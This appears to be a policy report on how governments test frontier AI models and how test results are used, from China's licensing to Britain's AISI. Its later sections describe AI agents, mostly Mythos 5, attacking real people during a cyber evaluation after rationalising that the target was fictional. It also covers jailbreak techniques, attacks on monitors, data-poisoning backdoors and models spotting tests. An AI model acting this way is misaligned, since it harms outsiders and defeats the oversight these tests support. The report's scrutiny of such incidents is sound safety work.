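China comes closest to licensing. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from 2024 requires testers to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company can run the tests itself or hire a firm, and officials then review the application.

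A Chinese test therefore has a stated criterion and a direct legal effect, which American and British tests lack. But the questions are largely about forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A government can set a pass mark without settling whether it measures the most important danger, and a model could pass this test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

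South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose models use the most computing power to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. The national AI Safety Institute does research and testing but does not license models. Certification is voluntary, though under the act providers of "high-impact" AI, such as medical systems, should try to obtain it and public bodies should favour certified products.

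Japan relies more on cooperation. Its 2025 AI law sets no fines for developers, and its AI Safety Institute writes guides to evaluation and red teaming. The institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* gives the results of international tests covering the world's languages and AI agents. A bad result in these tests has no automatic legal consequence.

Canada's institute, also abbreviated CAISI, has concentrated on research and on how evaluators should report their work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that people need enough information to understand a result and use it responsibly. The institute would still withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. Canada's proposed general AI law lapsed in January 2025. In September 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed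 instead to planned rules for chatbots and to C$150 million for safer AI research led by Yoshua Bengio (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Australia has one of the newest institutes, which the government announced in November 2025. In May 2026 it agreed with the British institute to share research and work on good evaluation practice. Australia has so far left enforcement mainly to existing regulators.

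India set up its institute in 2025 as a network of universities and other research partners. Much of the institute's work is on problems specific to India, such as the country's many languages. India's governance guidelines from that year favour voluntary measures and existing law over a new licensing system. India hosted a meeting of the international network at its AI summit in February 2026, but neither India nor China is a member.

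In these countries, except China, companies that want certification to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 generally buy it from a private certifier, which a national accreditation body may oversee. The safety institutes do not issue these certificates.

### What the international network does

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a renewed focus on the science, with Britain as coordinator.

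The new name fairly describes the network's work. It drops "safety" and does not include "assurance" or "certification". The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They range from a regulator with power to withdraw models to institutes with no power over developers. Measurement is probably the largest subject all ten can cooperate on.

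Joint tests let the members try one another's methods. The second exercise compared ways of testing models in different languages, which matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Swahili. The third tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Both exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so their results are a poor basis for ranking models.

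AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points from early 2026 on which the network's members agree. Evaluators should, for example, state their purpose beforehand, report uncertainty, check the records of their tests and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. Members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, how much to disclose, or whether every evaluation needs a model of how harm would occur.

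The guide that followed in July covers only existing automated tests. According to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the guide leaves out red teaming, agents and the interpretation of results. Leaving out interpretation matters most for assurance, because two countries can agree on how to obtain a score and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

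### Whether a result travels

None of the network's published agreements commits a member to accept another member's results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the more modest aim of making evaluations easier to compare.

Test results from different institutes are hard to compare. NAAIMES recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but lets them adapt their instructions to each model when they want its best performance. Suppose the Japanese institute finds that a model solves 40% of a set of tasks, and the British institute finds 55%. Both may have tested competently, but the British team may have found better instructions or allowed the model more computing power, so a regulator would be wrong to treat 40% as the most the model can do.

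Certificates are accepted across borders more easily than the results of frontier AI tests. Accreditation bodies have agreements to recognise one another's work, so a company in Singapore can often rely on a certificate from a firm that UKAS accredited in Britain. These agreements are possible because the certifiers apply the same written standard and the accreditation bodies inspect one another. Frontier testers have no equivalent standard for dangerous abilities and no system of mutual inspection.

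For now, countries share results by working together. AISI and CAISI issued a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and AISI has research agreements with Germany and Australia. The AI Office could consider a British finding when deciding whether to investigate a model, but Article 92 gives that finding no special status, and the office would still need its own evidence to fine a developer. Some duplication is useful because a second team may catch what the first one missed.

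### Two international declarations in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, published in full by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement calls on companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

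The demand uses the word "mandatory", but it is addressed to companies, and the statement does not commit any government to pass a law. It also does not specify who would decide whether an evaluator is qualified. A second demand is for governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to trusted evaluation. The third is for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds.

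The first 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Jefferson Public Radio later reported support from nearly 30 countries, citing the Finnish foreign ministry.

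The missing countries matter more than the number of signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and that the statement is not binding. Only five of the network's ten members signed initially. President Trump told the UN that week that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without the countries where most frontier developers are based, the signatories' main leverage is access to their own markets.

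On 9 November, Britain and France did sign a second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone also signed, as did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

The Paris text is more specific about assurance. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. An authority could use this wording to recognise another country's standard, which would be a step towards accepting its results. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a common format and to create a shared public repository.

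The developers made a weaker promise, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company could reasonably claim that it already does this. The common format may prove to be the more useful commitment, because outsiders can check whether the findings appear and are comparable.

### Who does what in ten jurisdictions

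The table covers each country's arrangements for frontier models, or its general AI rules if it has no separate arrangements for them. "Private certifiers" means firms that issue voluntary certificates.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests models | Who sets the criteria | Who oversees assessors | Who decides on release | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office and its experts; outside evaluators under the code | Lawmakers, standards bodies and the code | Commission for its experts; member states for notified bodies | Developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Article 92 does not require publication of results |
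| United Kingdom | AISI | Nobody for frontier safety; standards bodies for certificates | UKAS for accredited certifiers | Developer | Selected AISI results |
| United States | CAISI; NSA for classified cyber tests | Federal agencies for the cyber threshold; states for audits | California, under laws being phased in | Developer, though the White House has intervened | Few results, recently on Chinese models |
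| Singapore | Safety institute; private firms for applications | Customers and testers, using voluntary guidance | Accreditation body for private certifiers | Developer | Tools, guides and lessons from the pilot |
| Japan | Safety institute, partly through joint tests | Voluntary government guidance | Accreditation bodies for private certifiers | Developer | Guides and joint test reports |
| South Korea | Developers; safety institute | AI Basic Act and the science ministry | Accreditation body for private certifiers | Developer | Institute research and joint test reports |
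| Canada | Safety institute | No general AI law; voluntary standards | Accreditation body for private certifiers | Developer | Research and reporting guidance |
| Australia | Safety institute | Existing law and voluntary guidance | Accreditation body for private certifiers | Developer | Guidance, including the network's |
| India | Safety institute's research partners | Existing law and voluntary guidelines | Accreditation body for private certifiers | Developer | Research and guidelines |
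| China | Developers or firms they hire; officials review | Government and its standards committee | Internet regulator reviews the assessments | Internet regulator, for public services that could influence opinion | Lists of registered services |

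## Cases in which the boundary blurs

Most governments with an AI institute let it measure frontier models and leave any verdict to others. Developers, ministers, buyers and journalists then turn the measurements into verdicts, sometimes with the institute's help. This happened several times in 2026, and in one case the institute itself needed checking.

### Government testing in a system card

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some cards mention government testing. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities. These credits refer to faults, but a hurried buyer may remember only that a government institute examined the model and that the developer then released it, which sounds as if the model passed an inspection.

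AISI's descriptions of its tests leave much less room for this. Its summary of the GPT-5.5 test called the model one of the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks, which is at least as much a warning as a compliment and has no bearing on whether OpenAI had done enough to make the model safe. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, AISI explained that it had tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5 and that tests of whether models misbehave were "still nascent". A card could therefore state truthfully that AISI had tested Opus 4.5, but readers would not learn from that statement that AISI had examined an earlier version with immature methods.

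A card may report that AISI found a way round the safeguards and that the developer then fixed the fault. Unless AISI tested again, its evidence covers only the fault, and readers have to take the developer's word for the repair. Developers could prevent most of the confusion by stating which version AISI tested, for how long, and which repairs it retested.

Some people who relied on AISI's results had good reason to. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. These experts wanted to know about attacks on networks, and AISI had measured the model's ability to carry them out.

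Business buyers have less information to use. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* calls AISI a "standards body", which it is not, and recommends considering its findings when selecting a vendor. The same article reports that AISI had tested 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to get past their safeguards or make them do something illicit, and had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts. Because the models were anonymised and all of them were vulnerable, these results can't help a buyer choose between two suppliers, though they are a good reason to expect any model's safeguards to fail sometimes.

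Ministers also claim more than the tests show. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Kanishka Narayan said that AISI was evaluating new models "to test robust safeguards, to help keep people safe". He called the safeguards robust, but the tests are meant to find out whether they are. AISI's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

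GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the difference between knowing that a model was tested and knowing what the test found. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne that the institute had tested the model before release. The Cabinet Office cited the test to reassure the public before AISI published its finding that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Anyone who was reassured about Astra's behaviour by the government's statement was relying on a test without knowing its results.

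None of this is hard to explain to the public. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, an article for general readers, does so in one sentence, stating that the institute "does not approve or ban AI models".

### When AISI tests a repair it suggested

AISI's red team works with developers in a loop. It attacks a model's safeguards and shares the results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies, who leads the team, said in The Indian Express. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise reported in October 2025 that they were working with the British and American institutes to evaluate and strengthen safeguards, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

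AISI's red team measures how much effort it takes to get past safeguards. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced AISI's finding that safeguards were improving, and said in the same sentence that the institute was working with companies to strengthen them. The main evidence of improvement was a roughly 40-fold rise in the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak. If part of that rise came from repairs AISI had suggested, the institute was partly measuring the effect of its own advice.

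When a red team breaks a safeguard it helped repair, its motives hardly matter, because it has a working attack. Its result is less certain when it finds nothing. Testers who suggested a filter against reworded requests may spend most of their second visit on rewording, while a newcomer might have tried splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. AISI can therefore show as well as anyone that a repaired safeguard still fails, but a second team needs to check any finding that the repair works.

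The institute has at least continued to attack AI systems. In February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It had probably helped to defend some of those systems.

In October 2026 AISI took on a broader advisory role. The prime minister had promised at the United Nations on 22 September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices and controls the institute thought developers needed most urgently. AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", but hoped the practices could later inform formal technical standards.

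AISI tests the models of some companies it advises. For example, it now both tests monitoring and advises on it. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, which watch what AI agents do and raise an alarm. On 2 December it published its *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to how people can oversee AI systems and how best practice can help.

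General advice like this does not compromise a measurement. If AISI recommends monitoring and later finds that a company's monitor misses 30 attacks out of 100, the count does not depend on who recommended the monitor. The advice becomes a problem when somebody asks whether the company has done enough. If "enough" means following AISI's recommendations, a company could follow them all and still miss the 30 attacks. AISI would then have to either fail a company that had followed its advice or admit that the advice was inadequate.

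Nobody yet asks the institute to judge whether a company complies with AISI's practices, because they are voluntary and AISI does not certify companies. But standards bodies might adopt the practices, a future regulator might require compliance, and the regulator might then ask AISI, as the government's main source of expertise, whether a company had complied. To avoid this, AISI could stay out of compliance decisions about any standard it helped to write. A standard written now might also oblige companies to keep using a monitoring technique after it had stopped working. AISI warns that many of these techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

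### Chinese models and federal buyers

CAISI's public assessments in 2026 covered three Chinese open-weight (downloadable) models. NIST lists CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June. CAISI and AISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together.

The joint assessment found that Kimi K3 was less capable at cyber tasks than the leading American closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. AISI estimated from its own tests of the other two models that open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That estimate puts GLM-5.2 about level with closed models from roughly mid-November 2025 to mid-February 2026.

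Buyers can draw opposite conclusions from the same gap, and neither follows from a cyber test unless the buyer wants the model for cybersecurity. One buyer might take "Chinese models trail American ones" as advice to buy American. Another might see that AISI also found the gap had narrowed, and conclude that a free model only half a year behind is good value. Even for cybersecurity, the buyer needs a different comparison, because an office with a small budget will probably be choosing between Kimi K3 and a cheap American model, not the strongest one.

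For other purchases, low cyber capability might even be an advantage. A local council that wants a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection doesn't need a model that can break into networks. It needs to know whether the answers are accurate, where residents' data goes and whether the model contains a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes it misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. If the council runs an open model on its own computers, it doesn't have to send any data to the developer. A backdoor, which could also be in an American model, is harder to deal with because a tester can't try every possible trigger. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting one by corrupting a model's training data may be easier than people had believed.

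CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, so readers have reason to be wary of these assessments. AISI's participation in the Kimi K3 assessment and its separate results on the other two models make it unlikely that CAISI invented the gap. Selective publication is a more serious concern. Even if each result is accurate, buyers will learn only about the weaknesses of Chinese models if the government publishes its tests of those models and keeps its tests of American ones private.

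CAISI also reaches buyers directly through its agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, the federal AI platform. In principle this is a sound use of measurement, because the buyer knows what it wants the model for, can set a minimum score and has to answer for the purchase. In conformity assessment, this is a second-party check, one done by the buyer or someone acting for it.

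Others may mistake the buyer's check for a third party's. A company whose model reaches the platform has an incentive to advertise that CAISI evaluated it, and a hospital might take this as a federal endorsement. The hospital would not know whether the agency wanted the model for medical questions or for summarising meetings. If the General Services Administration published its criteria for each purchase, other buyers could at least see whether the government's needs resembled their own.

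### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had to suspend access to both. By 30 June the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a limited group of approved American organisations, and the government cleared Fable 5 for wider release. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

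News reports do not indicate that government tests found something alarming before customers lost access to the Anthropic model in June, or that later tests found the problem solved, though a customer could reasonably have assumed both. CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's head, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

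The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. In Transformer's account, the real contest was among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access. For GPT-5.6, Transformer reports only that CAISI's involvement in the delay and the approval was peripheral.

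Better test results might not have changed this, because in June officials had no agreed threshold to compare them with. The executive order requiring one was only weeks old and set a deadline of 1 August. Without a threshold, officials can use the same score to argue for opposite decisions. If a model completes a simulated attack, one official can argue that it is too dangerous to release, and another that network defenders need it urgently.

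The government's lifting of the controls is also weak evidence that the models were safe, because there is no sign that good behaviour was the reason for it. Less than a month later, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people during AISI's tests. That does not prove that officials were wrong to restore access, since AISI had switched off protections that ordinary users cannot remove.

In September the administration's interest shifted to who could test new models first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so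 either American authorities had already tested it or officials made an exception.

Asking to go first does not amount to using the results, and the request delayed a second opinion from AISI. When the institute resumed testing in October, Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Transformer reported that CAISI was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary framework then being prepared. With a threshold in place, test results should matter more than they did in June. However, the order creates no power to block a release, and the government used export controls for that purpose in June. A future restriction could again be a political decision, whether or not test results support it.

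### The test that reached real people

AISI's July 2026 incident is different because the tester was partly at fault. During a test of how well models could attack simulated networks, agents acted against real people and organisations, mostly while running on Mythos 5.

On 23 July AISI published its lessons from attacking other organisations' monitors. The unauthorised actions began two days later, on 25 July, and continued until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

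AISI published a fairly self-critical account a week later. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable for weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary before. It also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended more on alert people than on technical barriers. Before publishing, it told the software platform GitHub what had happened, helped remove what the agents had left there, and worked with the company to notify the users involved.

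AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

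### What AISI's inquiry found

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the record of the most serious run and cut it off just before the model acted against the volunteer who maintained a public software project. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful.

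With about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it still attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often justified attacking by claiming that the maintainer was fictional, but the evidence it cited did not support this. For example, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

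Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. AISI suspects this is partly because Opus 5.5 more often recognises that it may be in a test. A developer that cited this result to show that its newer model was safer would therefore be claiming more than AISI found.

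Journalists drew stronger conclusions than the experiment supports. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that the model agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway. But the researchers asked the model about harm in one copy of the situation and let it act in another. The mismatch is still worrying, but it shows only that the model's answers are a poor guide to its actions. The reasoning the model wrote while working is more direct evidence of whether it recognized the harm before attacking. The models tested considered possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model.

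Kumari describes the work as a "joint review" by AISI and Anthropic, which overstates how closely they worked. The two organisations published separate analyses on the same day, after sharing findings and agreeing that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The analyses agree on the main point, which makes it more credible. But "joint review" also understates the problem that neither organisation was a third party, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. Each could also have gained by shifting blame to the other, though there is little sign that either did.

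AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and in October it was sharing the records with METR for the review. METR works with AISI and has staff inside Anthropic. It is still a better judge of the incident than AISI or Anthropic, which were both part of it, especially if it can publish its findings without their approval.

### What laboratory accreditation would have caught

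Testing laboratories are usually checked through accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. The standard requires a laboratory to be competent and impartial, to show that its methods suit their purpose, and to keep records from which somebody could repeat a test. If work goes wrong, the laboratory must consider whether the same fault affected earlier results. In Britain, UKAS assessors would check all this.

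Those requirements match some of what went wrong in July better than others.

| What went wrong | Would accreditation probably have caught it? |
|---|---|
| A faulty instruction led agents in some runs to believe that the task had no permitted solution | Yes, if assessors examined how AISI checked its tasks |
| Later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind | Quite possibly; laboratories have to prevent one test from contaminating another |
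| AISI kept an old judgement about internet access as models improved | Perhaps; laboratories must review risks, but an assessor would have to know that this one had grown |
| Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone | Probably not, since experts did not yet think it necessary |
| No monitor watched the runs as they happened | Probably not, because a test can give a valid result without one |

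Accreditation mainly protects the people who rely on a result and was not designed to protect a volunteer programmer whom the test was never supposed to reach. An accredited AISI might have run a cleaner experiment, with correct instructions and independent runs, and still have let an agent loose on the internet. Assessors also visit only occasionally and examine particular methods, while AISI changes its methods constantly. Few people know enough about both laboratory standards and frontier models to assess this work well.

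Accreditation would help most with record-keeping, and private evaluators need it too. Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in cyber tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar case at OpenAI in a test with Irregular, the security company that also worked with AISI on computing budgets. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one scenario. An accredited laboratory should be able to tell each customer which of its runs such a fault affected, and the commentary asks whether an evaluator could do so if it discovered the fault three months later.

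Protecting outsiders requires different rules. On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that under these practices organisations should limit agents to approved network connections, attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and ask independent auditors to assess the controls. Senior leaders should also be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a test starts or resumes. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup.

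An auditor who applied these practices to AISI in early July would have found the missing monitor and the open internet access. An accreditation assessor would probably have overlooked the first and might have overlooked the second. But the practices are voluntary and American, and they came out more than two months after the incident. The international network's guide for evaluators, published two days before the unauthorised actions began, would not have helped because it does not cover agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the British government plans to amend its cybersecurity bill so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses and somebody can review them properly. The reported plans do not make clear whether AISI itself would have to report.

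AISI made its security changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief technology officer had warned after the incident that it would not be enough to detect problems once they had happened. The NCSC has the expertise to inspect AISI's new setup, but it would be checking work it had helped with. AISI announced that it had kept its commitments and decided for itself that it could resume testing. It may well have been right, but AISI's job is to test assurances of this kind when developers give them to the public.
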